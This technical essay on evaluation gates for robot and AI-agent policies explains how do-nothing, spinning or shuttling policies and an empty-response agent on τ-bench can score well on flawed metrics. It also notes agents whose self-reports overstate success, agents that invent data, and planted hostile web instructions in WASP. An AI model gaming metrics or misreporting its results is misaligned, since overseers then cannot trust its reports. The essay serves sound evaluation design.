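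A floor can instead depend on the obstacle the policy has to pass. *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (Hallgarten, Zapata et al., 2024) presents interPlan, a set of 80 simulated driving scenarios that builds on nuPlan, an older benchmark that also scores progress. If a parked car, construction zone or accident blocks the lane, the planner must make enough progress to pass it, and scores 0 if it gets stuck behind it. The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a simple planner that follows its lane and keeps a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, scored 0 on all four types of scenario with a stationary obstacle.

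This rule detects a car that drives up to an obstacle and stops, which a low minimum distance would miss. Meeting the rule doesn't show that the car passed the obstacle on purpose. The PDM-Open planner got past a parked car because it failed to follow a bend in its lane, and there happened to be no oncoming traffic.

The rule also measures nothing when the task has no obstacle. In 30 of the scenarios, the car had to change lanes to reach its destination. IDM and a similar planner, PDM-Closed, never reached the correct lane, but they scored 61 and 62 out of 100 because they drove smoothly and had no collisions. A version of IDM that could change lanes reached the correct lane 52% of the time but averaged only 54, partly because it avoided collisions in only 80% of scenarios. Hallgarten and colleagues had added completed lane changes to the score, but only as one part of a weighted average,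 so planners that never completed the task could still score higher than one that often did.

### Ending a stuck episode early

Stopping a test once a robot is stuck saves time but can also improve the robot's score. *Generalized Early Stopping in Evolutionary Direct Policy Search* (Arza, Le Goff and Hart) illustrates this with a motor that has to swing a pendulum upright. The policy loses up to 16.27 points per time step, depending on the pendulum's angle and speed. If it applies no force, the pendulum hangs straight down and the policy loses the maximum at every step.

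Suppose a good policy loses 5 points per step and runs for the full 1,000 steps, for a total of −5,000. If the software stops the do-nothing policy after 100 steps, its total is only −1,627. The worst possible policy then appears better than the good one, with about a third of the loss. Arza and colleagues therefore record a policy as the best so far only if it has run for the full time. They also describe adding a constant to each step's reward so that continuing always raises the total.

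The same problem affects any metric that grows over time. Suppose engineers end a robot arm's 60-second episode after 5 seconds without movement and record 5 seconds as its completion time. The do-nothing policy would then meet a 45-second ceiling that it would have failed if the episode had run in full. The software should mark the episode as a failure and record the full 60 seconds. It should also leave the episode out of any hourly rate or count it as 60 seconds long.

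### The trade-off between stopping and colliding

*Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2021) measured stopping and collisions together. A driving task counts towards its inertia rate if the car stays at almost zero speed for at least 15 seconds before the timeout. The earlier NoCrash study used 8 seconds. The inertia rate detects cars that stop and never restart, but can't distinguish them from cars held up by a traffic jam. It also misses a car that keeps crawling, or one that stops repeatedly for 14 seconds at a time.

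They tested several policies on 100 tasks in the same simulated town that the training data came from. DIM and RIP are earlier methods that imitate expert drivers. The Causal Imitative Model (CIM) compresses each view of the traffic into 128 variables and sets the car's speed using only the two that best predict the expert's speed. CIM-entangled is a version in which each variable may mix several features of the traffic. The constant-speed car follows DIM's planned path without slowing down.

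| Policy | Inertia rate | Collision rate | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant speed | 0% | 71% | 71% |
| DIM | 40% | 25% | 65% |
| RIP | 42% | 35% | 77% |
| CIM | 6% | 14% | 20% |
| CIM-entangled | 77% | 4% | 81% |

A ceiling on collisions alone would favour CIM-entangled, which was stuck in most of its tasks, and one on inertia alone would favour the car that never slowed down. Samsami and colleagues explain that using more throttle can reduce a car's inertia rate, but the car then drives faster and is more likely to collide. They therefore compare methods by the sum of the two rates, weighted equally.

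CIM had lower rates of both failures than DIM and RIP, so the trade-off isn't absolute. It is clearer between similar designs. A version of CIM that used all 128 variables had slightly less inertia (4%) but more collisions (18%).

With equal weights, a car that never moved would have a sum of at least 100%, so the combined rate does penalise inaction. But a collision is much worse than a delay, and an evaluator who reasonably gave it more weight could end up ranking a motionless car above CIM. If a collision counted seven times as much as an inertia failure, CIM would score 6 + 7 × 14 = 104, while a motionless car would score 100 as long as nobody drove into it. Separate ceilings avoid this problem. For example, a gate that allowed at most 10% inertia and 15% collisions would accept only CIM from the table, regardless of how serious a collision was.

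Even together, the two rates don't cover every failure. Both would be zero for a car that drove round the block until time ran out, without stopping or hitting anything.

### Limits on both sides

If a task needs physical contact, zero contacts is a failure and too many may also be one. The metric then needs a two-sided limit,

*L* ≤ *m* ≤ *U*, with *L* > 0.

An arm that has to pick up a part must touch it at least once. Engineers might allow up to three contacts so that the arm can adjust its grip twice. In the earlier trials of degenerate policies, one policy gripped and released the part 20 times. It met the minimum of one contact, but a maximum of three would reject it.

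The gate should count needed and unwanted contacts separately. Suppose it only requires one to three contacts in total per episode. An arm that picks up the part cleanly passes with one contact, but so does an arm that never touches the part and knocks the tray once. If the gate instead requires one to three contacts with the part and caps other contacts at an average of 0.20 per episode, the second arm fails both requirements. The range for needed contacts should apply to each episode, not to the average.

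Francis and colleagues similarly count a mobile robot's collisions with walls separately from its collisions with people. They point out that it may be acceptable for a factory robot to bump a guardrail at the edge of its workspace, whereas a robot in someone's home should avoid damaging the walls. Whether a contact is acceptable therefore depends on the setting as well as on what the robot hits.

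For the robot arm, engineers can start by listing which objects are allowed to touch. The gripper can touch the part and the part can touch the tray, but the gripper shouldn't touch the table. This list isn't always enough, since closing the fingers around a part and sweeping it off the table both involve contact between the gripper and the part. The software can distinguish them by checking the stage of the task, the force, or whether the part was between the fingers. A simulator can usually report which objects touched. On a real arm, a force sensor may detect contact without identifying the objects, so engineers may have to check some episodes on video.

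The same approach works for outputs, although a robot can meet a minimum and maximum number of messages by sending filler. If the robot has to send a particular message when it finishes, that message needs its own check.

### Activity that achieves nothing

Arza and colleagues give the example of a two-wheeled robot that continuously spins on the spot. A movement detector would register it as moving, although more time won't bring it closer to success. The robot would also pass a minimum wheel-rotation requirement, and its stop fraction would be zero if measured from wheel speed.

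Choosing a more specific movement helps a little. Arza and colleagues also tested policies that play the video game Super Mario, where the character has to travel right to finish the level. An earlier program for the same game ended an episode if the character hadn't moved horizontally for 50 steps in a row. This rule catches a character that jumps on the spot but not one that walks left and right.

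Their own method uses only the task score, not movement. It scores a new policy at the current step and a fixed number of steps earlier, and compares these scores with those of the best policy so far at the same two steps. If the higher of the new policy's two scores is below the lower of the best policy's two, the method ends the test. When the score depends on distance towards a goal, the spinning robot soon falls behind. The method saved up to 75% of computing time in their experiments, but it needs a score that shows progress before the end of the task.

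A policy can also learn to do just enough to meet the activity minimum. Suppose training deducts 1 point per metre of movement and 10 points for moving less than 2 metres, and the policy can't yet do the task. It loses 10 points by standing still, 5 by moving 5 metres, and only 2 by moving exactly 2 metres, so its best choice is to move 2 metres in any direction and stop. Engineers can look for this by plotting the activity in each episode. If many unsuccessful episodes end just above the minimum, the policy has probably adapted to it, and they should switch to a measure that wasn't part of the training reward.

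Even a reward for approaching the goal can give points for useless movement. To reduce oscillation, Gong and colleagues gave their robot 5 points for each metre it moved towards the goal but deducted only 2 for each metre it moved away. A robot that goes 1 metre forward and 1 metre back therefore gains 3 points and ends where it started. They don't report that their robot exploited this, and it also received 20 points for reaching the goal and lost points if time ran out. But a robot that shuttled back and forth would pass an activity floor that used the same formula. Subtracting the final distance to the goal from the starting distance avoids this, because the two movements cancel out.

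For exploration, where the robot has no fixed goal, Gong and colleagues divided the floor into half-metre squares. The robot got a full bonus for its first visit to a square, a tenth of that for its second and nothing afterwards. They preferred this to penalising a lack of variety in direction, which would have encouraged the robot to oscillate. A gate could require the robot to visit a minimum number of different squares, which it can't do by repeating the same movement.

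### Choosing what to measure

The table below compares four measures for a robot that has 60 seconds to deliver a parcel 10 metres away. Its subtasks are to collect the parcel, pass through a door and hand the parcel over. The robot and its wheels move at up to 0.5 m/s, and the figures are illustrative. Displacement is the robot's greatest distance from its starting point, and progress is the reduction in its distance from the goal.

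| Behaviour | Wheel travel | Displacement | Progress | Subtasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still | 0 m | 0 m | 0 m | 0 |
| Spins on the spot | 30 m | 0 m | 0 m | 0 |
| Shuttles 1 m forward and back | 30 m | 1 m | 0 m | 0 |
| Drives 10 m the wrong way | 10 m | 10 m | −10 m | 0 |
| Collects the parcel, stops at the door | 6 m | 6 m | 6 m | 1 |
| Delivers the parcel | 11 m | 10 m | 10 m | 3 |

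A minimum of 5 metres of wheel travel rejects only the robot that stands still. The robots that spin or shuttle back and forth record more wheel travel than the one that completed its delivery in 11 metres. Wheel travel is easy to record, but a robot can accumulate it without doing anything useful.

A minimum displacement of 5 metres also rejects spinning and shuttling, but the robot can still meet it by driving in the wrong direction. Displacement is most useful when the robot can go only one way, as in the straight-road driving test. It has a further weakness for a robot arm, which can swing 50 centimetres through empty air without touching the part.

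A robot that goes the wrong way fails a progress requirement, but one that stops at the door can still pass. Engineers also have to know where the goal is and measure the distance to it properly. For an arm that moves a part to a tray, the part's distance from the tray is a better measure than the gripper's, since an empty gripper can approach the tray.

A floor of two completed subtasks rejects every unsuccessful behaviour in the table. It is the hardest of these floors to meet without useful work, but it also takes the most effort to set up, because the software must detect when each subtask is complete. Each subtask should count only once, or a robot could meet the floor by collecting the parcel, putting it down and collecting it again. In the earlier kitchen tests, a robot that kept picking up and putting down the same mug could have avoided being counted as stalled, because a subgoal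 kept changing status.

The order of the subtasks and the final state also matter. A robot that collects the parcel, passes through the door and drops the parcel in the corridor has completed two subtasks, so it meets the floor without delivering anything. Raising the floor to three would reject this run if the software checks that the recipient has the parcel, not just that the robot released it.

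## Requiring results and combining them with limits on harm

A gate needs an outcome rate, the share of all episodes in which testers verify the intended result. Without one, it cannot reject a robot that moves, makes progress and completes two subtasks but drops its parcel in the corridor instead of delivering it. The gate must also combine this rate with its limits on harm. Some common methods of combining them let a policy make up for unfinished work with good scores for safety and smoothness.

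### Defining an outcome that inaction can't produce

Engineers can write the intended result as a yes-or-no test *G* on the state of the world. For the robot arm, *G* is true when the part is in the tray. If *x*(0) is the state at the start of an episode and *x*(*T*) the state at the end, the episode succeeds only if

*G*(*x*(0)) is false and *G*(*x*(*T*)) is true.

The outcome rate is the number of successful episodes divided by the number of episodes started, including those that crash or time out. If the answer to *G* can change only through the policy's actions, a do-nothing policy has an outcome rate of 0, so any floor above 0 rejects it.

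The condition on the start state is easy to forget. If nobody empties the tray before 30 of the 200 episodes, a gate that checks only the end state will give a do-nothing policy an outcome rate of 15%. The software should evaluate *G* before each episode and stop the test if it is already true.

Partial credit needs the same precaution. *ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) tested three web agents on 375 business tasks, such as changing settings in a software project or updating customer records. One of its measures gives credit for a task if any success check passes. The most capable agent earned this credit on 46.9% of tasks but fully completed only about 34%. With a measure like this, an agent that did nothing would get credit for any task with a check that is true from the start.

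The required result can also occur without any action by the policy. A colleague might put the part in the tray, or a customer might cancel the order that an agent was supposed to cancel. Engineers can measure how often this happens by running the do-nothing policy in the same conditions. If it "succeeds" in 4% of episodes, they should find the cause, or at least set the floor well above 4%. For a database, they can also check which account made each change.

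The test should cover everything that matters about the end state. A part may land in the tray and bounce out, so the software should wait a few seconds before checking. An agent may cancel the right order and two others. To catch that, the software can compare the whole database before and after the episode and require that only the requested records changed.

### Claimed and actual results

A policy's own report is weak evidence of success. Suppose the robot arm sends a message at the end of each episode to report whether it placed the part, while a scale under the tray measures whether a part arrived. These results are illustrative:

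| | Scale detects a part | Scale detects nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy reports success | 164 | 26 | 190 |
| Policy reports failure | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 168 | 32 | 200 |

The outcome rate is 95% based on the policy's messages and 84% based on the scale's readings. A gate with a 90% floor would therefore accept the policy only if it used the messages. A policy that always reported success without moving would have a claimed rate of 100% and an actual rate of 0%.

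An independent check relies on evidence that the policy can change only by doing the task. A second program that reads the policy's own camera isn't fully independent, because both could mistake a reflection for a part. A scale can also give a false result if the arm presses on the tray, so the software should take the reading after the arm has moved away.

A language-model agent asked to issue a refund may leave several kinds of evidence: a message telling the customer that the money is on its way, a "success" reply from the payment tool, and a payment in the company's ledger. The evaluation software should check the ledger, because a tool can report a change that never happened, as in MedAgentBench. In the database migration that Grynets and colleagues tested, far fewer pieces of code had run than a reader might have assumed.

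Sometimes the required result is a message. Some of Levy and colleagues' rules require an agent to ask for confirmation before an irreversible action, such as deleting a record. Their software compares the agent's message with the required wording and allows small differences. This is a reasonable way to check that the agent asked, but it can't show whether the agent would respect a refusal, because the simulated user always approves.

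The checker also makes mistakes. Running the do-nothing policy and the known-good solution can reveal some of them, such as a scale that fails to register a part in the tray.

Testers also have to decide whether to count several attempts at a task as one episode. Levy and colleagues gave each agent three attempts at a task and counted it as completed if any attempt succeeded. Their most capable agent completed 20% of tasks with at least one attempt that broke no rules, but only 5% of tasks with three such attempts. If a policy will get only one chance at each job in use, the gate should count every attempt separately.

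### Averages, products and separate conditions

Suppose the engineers now give the robot arm three scores between 0 and 1. *O* is the outcome rate, *S* is the share of episodes without an unwanted contact, and *M* is a smoothness score. They could combine these scores in several ways:

- a weighted average, such as (5*O* + 5*S* + 2*M*)/12
- a product, *O* × *S* × *M*
- separate conditions that must all hold, such as *O* ≥ 0.80, *S* ≥ 0.80 and *M* ≥ 0.50

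The table below applies all three methods to four illustrative policies.

| Policy | *O* | *S* | *M* | Average | Product | Separate conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do-nothing | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.58 | 0 | fail |
| Hesitant | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.52 | fail |
| Reckless | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.29 | fail |
| Careful | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.58 | pass |

The weighted average gives the do-nothing policy more than half marks. If the outcome rate has a share *w* of the total weight and all the other scores are perfect, a do-nothing policy gets 1 − *w*. A pass mark of θ rejects it only if *w* is greater than 1 − θ. Even then, a policy that rarely succeeds may pass. With perfect scores elsewhere, the lowest outcome rate that passes is

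1 − (1 − θ)/*w*.

Here *w* is 5/12, so a pass mark of 0.75 would accept a policy that placed the part in only 40% of episodes. Adding more metrics that reward caution lets a policy pass with even fewer placements, unless the engineers also raise the weight on the outcome.

Multiplying the scores together gives the do-nothing policy zero because it completes no work, however good its other scores are. But a 10% loss of smoothness lowers the product as much as a 10% loss of completed work, which is why the careful policy scores only slightly higher than the hesitant one. The product also shrinks as engineers add metrics, so a policy that scores 0.9 on each of six metrics has a product of 0.53.

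Separate conditions prevent any such trade, so smooth movement can't make up for missing parts. Engineers can also choose each threshold by asking what the job requires. But the verdict doesn't rank the policies, and one with an outcome rate of 0.79 fails just as one with a rate of 0 does. A team that needs a ranking can apply the conditions first and then use an average to compare the policies that pass.

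None of these methods is reliable if the team calculates each score over the whole test and only then combines them. Suppose a policy stands still in half its episodes and places the part in the other half, but knocks something over every time it does so. *O* and *S* are both 0.5, although no episode was both safe and successful. In general, the share of episodes that are both lies between

max(0, *O* + *S* − 1) and min(*O*, *S*).

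If both rates are exactly 0.80, it could be anywhere from 60% to 80%. The team has to count these episodes directly.

### Two driving scores

In the interPlan driving tests, a weighted average rewarded planners that never reached the correct lane. *NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a benchmark that multiplies an average of this kind by two safety scores. The policy receives real sensor data and plans a path for the next four seconds, and a simulator works out what would happen if the car followed it. The score, called the PDM Score, is

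NC × DAC × (5EP + 5TTC + 2C)/12.

- NC (no collisions) is 0 if the car causes a collision with a road user, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and 1 otherwise.
- DAC (drivable area compliance) is 1 if the car stays on the road and 0 if it doesn't.
- EP (ego progress) is the car's progress along its route, divided by an estimate of how far it could safely have gone.
- TTC (time to collision) is 1 unless the car comes too close to a collision, judged by its current speed and direction.
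- C (comfort) is 1 if acceleration and jerk stay within limits.

A car that makes no progress but gets full marks for everything else scores (0 + 5 + 2)/12, or 0.58. Both multipliers check only for harm, so neither reduces the score of a car that stays where it is. The published results don't include a stationary car, but they give a sense of scale:

| Driver | PDM Score |
|---|---|
| Constant speed and direction | 0.21 |
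| Stationary, with full marks except for progress (calculated) | 0.58 |
| Network without cameras or other external sensors | 0.66 |
| TransFuser, a network with cameras and a laser scanner | 0.84 |
| Human | 0.95 |

Equal weights would have left the top three places in the benchmark's first competition unchanged, but they would raise a stationary car's score to 2/3.

The calculated figure is only approximate, because the score depends on how each scene begins. If the car is already moving, a plan to stay in one place makes it brake. Suppose the car starts at 8 m/s, brakes at 4 m/s² and could safely have travelled 32 metres. It stops after 8 metres, so EP is 0.25. With full marks for safety, the plan scores 0.69 if the braking is within the comfort limits and 0.52 if it isn't.

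Stopping suddenly could also cause a crash, but this would usually have little effect on the score. The other vehicles follow their recorded paths whatever the tested car does, so the one behind may drive into it. *NAVSIM* doesn't penalise a car for being hit from behind, or for certain collisions that happen while it is stationary. These exemptions are reasonable for a car waiting at a red light, but they also cover one that has stopped for no reason.

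The benchmark discards low progress scores in scenes where the car could have gone less than 5 metres. A stationary car would then get full marks overall if the calculation either left progress out or counted it as 1. Full marks make sense in a traffic jam, but a benchmark made mostly of such scenes would be a poor test of whether a policy can drive. The benchmark's developers therefore removed scenes that a car could handle by keeping its speed and direction constant, including many in which the car stood still. The filtering cut the constant-speed car's score from 79% to 22%, while the human score rose from 91% to 95%.

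The older nuPlan benchmark deals with inaction more directly. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) gives its weights as 5 for time to collision, 5 for progress, 4 for obeying the speed limit and 2 for comfort. A stationary car that scored zero for progress and full marks for the rest would have a weighted average of 11/16, or 0.69. UrbanDriver, a network trained to imitate human drivers, scored slightly lower, with 0.68 in recorded traffic and 0.67 in traffic that reacted to it.

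But nuPlan also multiplies the average by a "making progress" score, which is 0 if the car's progress relative to a human driver's in the same scene falls below a set threshold. The stationary car's score therefore drops from 0.69 to 0. Even the top four entries in the first nuPlan competition failed this requirement in 0.6% to 7.1% of scenes with recorded traffic.

The rule works only below its threshold. If the threshold is 20%, a car that covers 21% of the human driver's distance and loses no marks for anything else scores (5 × 0.21 + 11)/16, or 0.75. The Intelligent Driver Model, the best of the baseline planners, scored 0.73 with recorded traffic and 0.76 with reactive traffic. The slow car could therefore score about as well as the best baseline. Karnchanachari and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics reward conservative driving. A team using such a score as a gate would need a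 separate, higher floor on progress or on the share of journeys completed.

### Counting tasks completed without a violation

Completion under policy is the share of tasks that an agent completes without breaking any rule. The word "policy" in this name means a rule set by an organisation or user, not the system under test. For *N* tasks, let *C*ᵢ be 1 if the agent completes task *i* and 0 if it doesn't, and let *R*ᵢ be 1 if it breaks no rules and 0 if it breaks any. Then

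completion under policy = (*C*₁*R*₁ + *C*₂*R*₂ + … + *C*ₙ*R*ₙ)/*N*.

This score is a product within each task, averaged across tasks. A do-nothing agent gets *C*ᵢ = 0 on every task that requires a change, so it scores zero on those tasks even though it breaks no rules.

Levy and colleagues introduced this measure for their web agents, which had to follow 3,057 rules across the 375 tasks. On average, the agents completed 24.3% of tasks but only 15.0% without a violation, so they broke at least one rule in more than a third of the tasks they completed. All three agents used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so these rates don't describe current agents.

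| Agent | Completed | Completed without a violation | Share of completed tasks without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Workflow Memory | 34% | 20% | 59% |
| WorkArena Legacy | 26% | 15% | 58% |
| WebVoyager | 12.8% | 10.3% | 80% |

WebVoyager has the best ratio in the last column. Levy and colleagues attribute this to the agent rarely getting far enough for the rules to apply, so some of its compliance was probably vacuous. A gate should set a minimum for completion under policy rather than for this ratio, which can improve when an agent attempts less.

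Completion under policy also depended on the number of rules, falling from 18.2% on tasks with one rule to 7.1% on tasks with the most, while plain completion hardly changed. Some decline is inevitable. An agent that followed each rule 95% of the time, with independent lapses, would follow all of them on 77% of tasks with five rules and 60% of tasks with ten. Two teams can therefore compare their rates only if their tasks have similar sets of rules.

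*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) calls the same measure "success under policy". It tested agents that operate a computer, also built on GPT-4o, on two benchmarks. WASP plants hostile instructions in web pages, and OS-Harm tests for unsafe behaviour in desktop tasks. The table compares an agent without added protection to one given general safety instructions. The last two rows cover only the OS-Harm tasks whose risks appear later, such as storing a password as plain text.

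| Test | Agent | Completed | Followed the rules | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WASP | Unprotected | 63.1% | 54.8% | 51.2% |
| WASP | Safety instructions | 54.8% | 77.4% | 54.8% |
| OS-Harm | Unprotected | 22.0% | 87.0% | 22.0% |
| OS-Harm | Safety instructions | 16.0% | 95.0% | 15.0% |
| OS-Harm, later risks | Unprotected | 22.7% | 93.2% | 22.7% |
| OS-Harm, later risks | Safety instructions | 2.3% | 100% | 2.3% |

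On the tasks with later risks, the agent given the instructions complied perfectly but completed almost no work. A gate that checked only compliance would have selected this agent, which finished about one task in 44, over the one that finished ten. Chen and colleagues found that such prompts often kept the agent safe without helping it make progress.

On WASP, the agent given the instructions completed fewer tasks overall but more without a violation, so a gate based on completion alone would have ranked the worse agent higher. Multiplying the unprotected agent's two overall rates (63.1% and 54.8%) would also have been misleading, because the result is 34.6%, while the agent actually completed 51.2% of tasks without a violation.

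The reliability of these figures depends on how the researchers verified each result. Chen and colleagues used fixed rules to decide whether a WASP task succeeded, but a language model judged success on OS-Harm and compliance on both benchmarks. Such a judge can be fooled, as the constant answers in the earlier experiments showed.

The corresponding measure for a robot is safe success, which the NoCrash driving tests used as their definition of success. For the robot arm, an episode would be a safe success if the part reached the tray within 60 seconds and the arm made no unwanted contact.

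A gate should require a minimum rate of safe success and separately limit the number and severity of violations, because the safe-success rate doesn't distinguish harmless failures from harmful ones. Suppose two robot arms both have a safe-success rate of 80%. In the remaining episodes, one stops and waits for help while the other knocks over equipment. The second arm is far more dangerous. Similarly, a light touch and a violent collision lower the rate by the same amount.

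### Why activity measures are still useful

When a gate verifies results, floors on activity and ceilings on stopping are mostly redundant for short tasks with an easy and reliable check, because a policy that does nothing already fails the outcome floor. They are less redundant for the many tasks that are longer or lack such a check.

The result may arrive late. A bank may take several days to complete a refund that an agent requested, but the team can check within seconds whether the agent submitted the request. The result may also be rare. If a robot patrols a factory 200 times and there are only two leaks to find, missing one lowers its detection rate from 100% to 50%. After every patrol, the team can measure the share of the route the robot inspected, which shows whether it was in a position to find a leak.

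Other results are expensive to verify. To test a weld's strength, engineers may have to cut it open, which destroys the product. If a robot makes 200 welds, they could cut open ten and record the robot's movements for all 200. The ten tests would show whether the movement data predict good welds. If the data don't, the engineers have to test more welds, because the robot could be making the right movements with no wire in its welding torch.

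Activity measures can also give early warning. Suppose every version of the robot arm's software needs 38 seconds of movement to place a part, but the total pause time grows from 2 seconds in version 1 to 10 seconds in version 2 and 18 seconds in version 3. The arm finishes in 40, 48 and then 56 seconds, so it always meets the 60-second limit and its outcome rate doesn't change. Its stop fraction, however, rises from 0.05 to 0.21 and then 0.32. If version 4 pauses for 8 seconds longer than version 3, it will take 64 seconds and fail every episode.

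The same data help engineers find the fault after a failure, because an outcome rate of zero doesn't show how far the policy got. On about 13% of tasks in Levy and colleagues' tests, the most capable agent passed at least one check but didn't finish. Engineers can search those episodes for steps the agent can't perform, whereas tasks on which it passed no checks may point to a problem nearer the start.

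### Finding out which requirement failed

A joint rate doesn't explain why a policy failed. An agent that completes 22% of tasks without a violation might break rules constantly, or it might follow them all and rarely finish anything. The team can find out by reporting the completion rate and the compliance rate beside the joint rate. Those three figures are enough to divide all the tasks into four groups:

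- completed with a violation = completed − both
- not completed, no violation = followed the rules − both
- not completed, with a violation = 100% − completed − followed the rules + both

The fourth group is the joint rate itself. These are the results for Chen and colleagues' unprotected agent:

| Result | WASP | OS-Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Completed, no violation | 51.2% | 22% |
| Completed with a violation | 11.9% | 0% |
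| Not completed, no violation | 3.6% | 65% |
| Not completed, with a violation | 33.3% | 13% |

On OS-Harm, the agent broke rules on 13% of tasks. It completed none of those tasks, so plain completion and completion under policy are both 22%, and subtracting one rate from the other misses the violations. The agent failed a larger group of tasks without breaking a rule, so most of the lost score came from unfinished work. On WASP, most failures involved a violation, so the team would need to work on the agent's resistance to hostile instructions.

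Levy and colleagues break violations down by type of rule, dividing the number of violations of each type by the number of rules of that type. About 70% of their agents' violations involved acting without the user's consent or departing from instructions, for example by inventing data. The agents rarely broke rules about which areas of a website they could enter, but Levy and colleagues suspect that the agents seldom got far enough to face those rules. Dividing instead by the number of times each type of rule applied would show how often the agents broke a rule when they had the chance.

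Combined driving scores hide differences in the same way. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sequence of Expert*, trained a planner called planTF four times with different random seeds and reported every component of its nuPlan score. Two of the runs had nearly equal totals, 84.9 and 85.7 out of 100, but the first scored 88.4 for progress and 94.6 for avoiding collisions, while the second scored 92.5 and 92.0. A gate that required at least 90 for progress and 94 for avoiding collisions would reject both, and engineers would have to make the first planner drive further and the second avoid more collisions.

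## Testing cases where stopping, refusing or holding still is correct

A gate that requires a result in every episode will reject some policies for behaving correctly. A robot arm should stay still while someone's hand is in its workspace, and an agent should refuse a refund that the company's rules forbid. If the gate counted these responses as failures, it would favour policies that act regardless. The test therefore needs hold cases like these as well as act cases, where the right response is to act. Activity floors and stop-fraction ceilings should apply only to the act cases.

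### Scoring act cases and hold cases

Suppose a share *h* of the cases are hold cases. Let *A* be the policy's success rate on act cases and *B* its success rate on hold cases. The pooled success rate is then

(1 − *h*)*A* + *hB*.

A do-nothing policy fails every act case and passes every hold case, so its score equals *h*, the fraction of cases that are hold cases. If 38% of the cases are hold cases, it scores 38%, and adding more hold cases would raise its score. A policy that acts in every case, and completes every act case, scores 1 − *h*.

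The formula

*A* + *B* − 1

gives zero to both policies, since 0 + 1 − 1 and 1 + 0 − 1 are both 0. Medical statisticians use the same formula, under the name Youden's index, to judge diagnostic tests. It also gives at most zero to a policy that decides at random. If the policy acts in a share *p* of cases, whatever the case requires, it completes at most *p* of the act cases and holds in 1 − *p* of the hold cases. A score clearly above zero therefore shows that the policy's behaviour depends on the case. The score doesn't depend on *h*, so the team can't change it just by adding more cases of one kind.

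The table below compares this score with the pooled rate and with separate floors of 0.80 for *A* and 0.95 for *B*. The policies are illustrative, and 38% of the cases are hold cases.

| Policy | *A* | *B* | Pooled rate | *A* + *B* − 1 | Separate floors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do-nothing | 0 | 1 | 0.38 | 0 | fail |
| Always acts | 1 | 0 | 0.62 | 0 | fail |
| Acts at random, half the time | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | fail |
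| Timid | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.60 | fail |
| Rash | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.60 | fail |
| Sound | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.84 | pass |

The timid and rash policies both have a combined score of 0.60, but the rash one acts wrongly in 38% of hold cases and the timid one in only 2%. For an arm working near people's hands, the rash policy is much worse. As with outcomes and harm, a gate therefore works better with separate floors for act cases and hold cases. Engineers can use the combined score to rank the policies that pass.

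The two floors must add up to more than 1. With floors of 0.50 and 0.50, a policy that tossed a coin at the start of each episode to decide whether to act could pass, if it was competent whenever it acted. With floors of 0.80 and 0.95, any policy that passes has a combined score of at least 0.75.

Engineers can make a hold case harder to pass by accident if they pair it with a case that calls for action and differs only in the fact that decides the right response. For example, a customer asks to move a flight in both cases, but the ticket allows changes in only one. An agent that reacts only to the wording of the request will treat both cases alike and get one wrong. The team can measure the share of pairs in which the policy gets both cases right. By the rule given earlier for overlapping rates, this share lies between *A* + *B* − 1 and the smaller of *A* and *B*. For the sound policy, that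 is between 84% and 88%.

A single episode can also require the policy both to hold still and to act. Suppose a hand enters the arm's workspace after 10 seconds and leaves after 20. The arm has to stay still while the hand is there, but must also place the part in the tray within 60 seconds. A do-nothing policy fails because the tray stays empty, and one that ignores people fails because it moves near the hand. Such episodes test whether the policy resumes work after stopping, which a hold case that ends with the arm at rest can't show.

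### The empty agent on τ-bench

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes τ-bench's comparison of the final database with a target as unambiguous and free of subjectivity. The comparison is easy to repeat, but in some airline tasks it can't distinguish an agent that read the rules and refused from one that never replied. The simulated customers in these tasks ask for something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, so the target is the unchanged database. An agent that invents a reason to refuse also matches it.

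These deliberately impossible requests make up 19 of the 50 airline tasks (38%) and 6% of the benchmark's retail tasks. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent returning empty responses passed all 19 of the impossible airline tasks, giving it a higher success rate on the airline tasks than an agent built on GPT-4o (38% against 35%). They also found that in 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of retail tasks, the scorer looked only for certain text in the reply, so an agent that printed the entire database would pass.

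Whether the empty agent beats GPT-4o depends on which GPT-4o result one uses. A copy of the *τ-bench* code repository lists a GPT-4o agent at 42.0% on the airline tasks, and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 46.0% and 36.0%. The empty agent would have ranked close behind GPT-4o and above the lower-scoring Claude version.

The repository also measures consistency, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of four attempts at a task. On this measure, the GPT-4o agent falls to 20.0% and the better Claude agent to 22.5%, but the empty agent would stay at 38% because it does the same thing every time. Requiring consistent success is normally sensible, but it gives a do-nothing policy a further advantage if the test contains unprotected hold cases.

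The pooled figures also make it hard to judge the real agents. The agent that scored 42.0% completed only about 6% of the 31 possible requests if it handled all 19 impossible ones correctly, but about 68% if it handled none of them correctly. Separate rates for the two groups would have shown how well it did on each.

### What later versions corrected

Later versions have corrected other faults in these tasks. Princeton's *Benchmark*, a page of results for τ-bench's airline tasks, uses a cleaned set of 26 tasks and excludes the other 24 for errors in their grading or instructions. Some answer keys required the agent to cancel a flight against the rules, or to issue a certificate when the conditions for one weren't met. These were hold cases wrongly labelled as act cases, so an agent could pass only by breaking the rules. Other tasks referred to past dates, which made the requested action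 impossible.

Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, announced a new version in March 2026. The announcement, *𝜏³-Bench*, describes further repairs to the airline, retail and telecom tasks. The repairs correct wrong expected actions, remove ambiguities and tighten the scoring criteria. Many came from outside audits, especially one by Amazon, and from user submissions.

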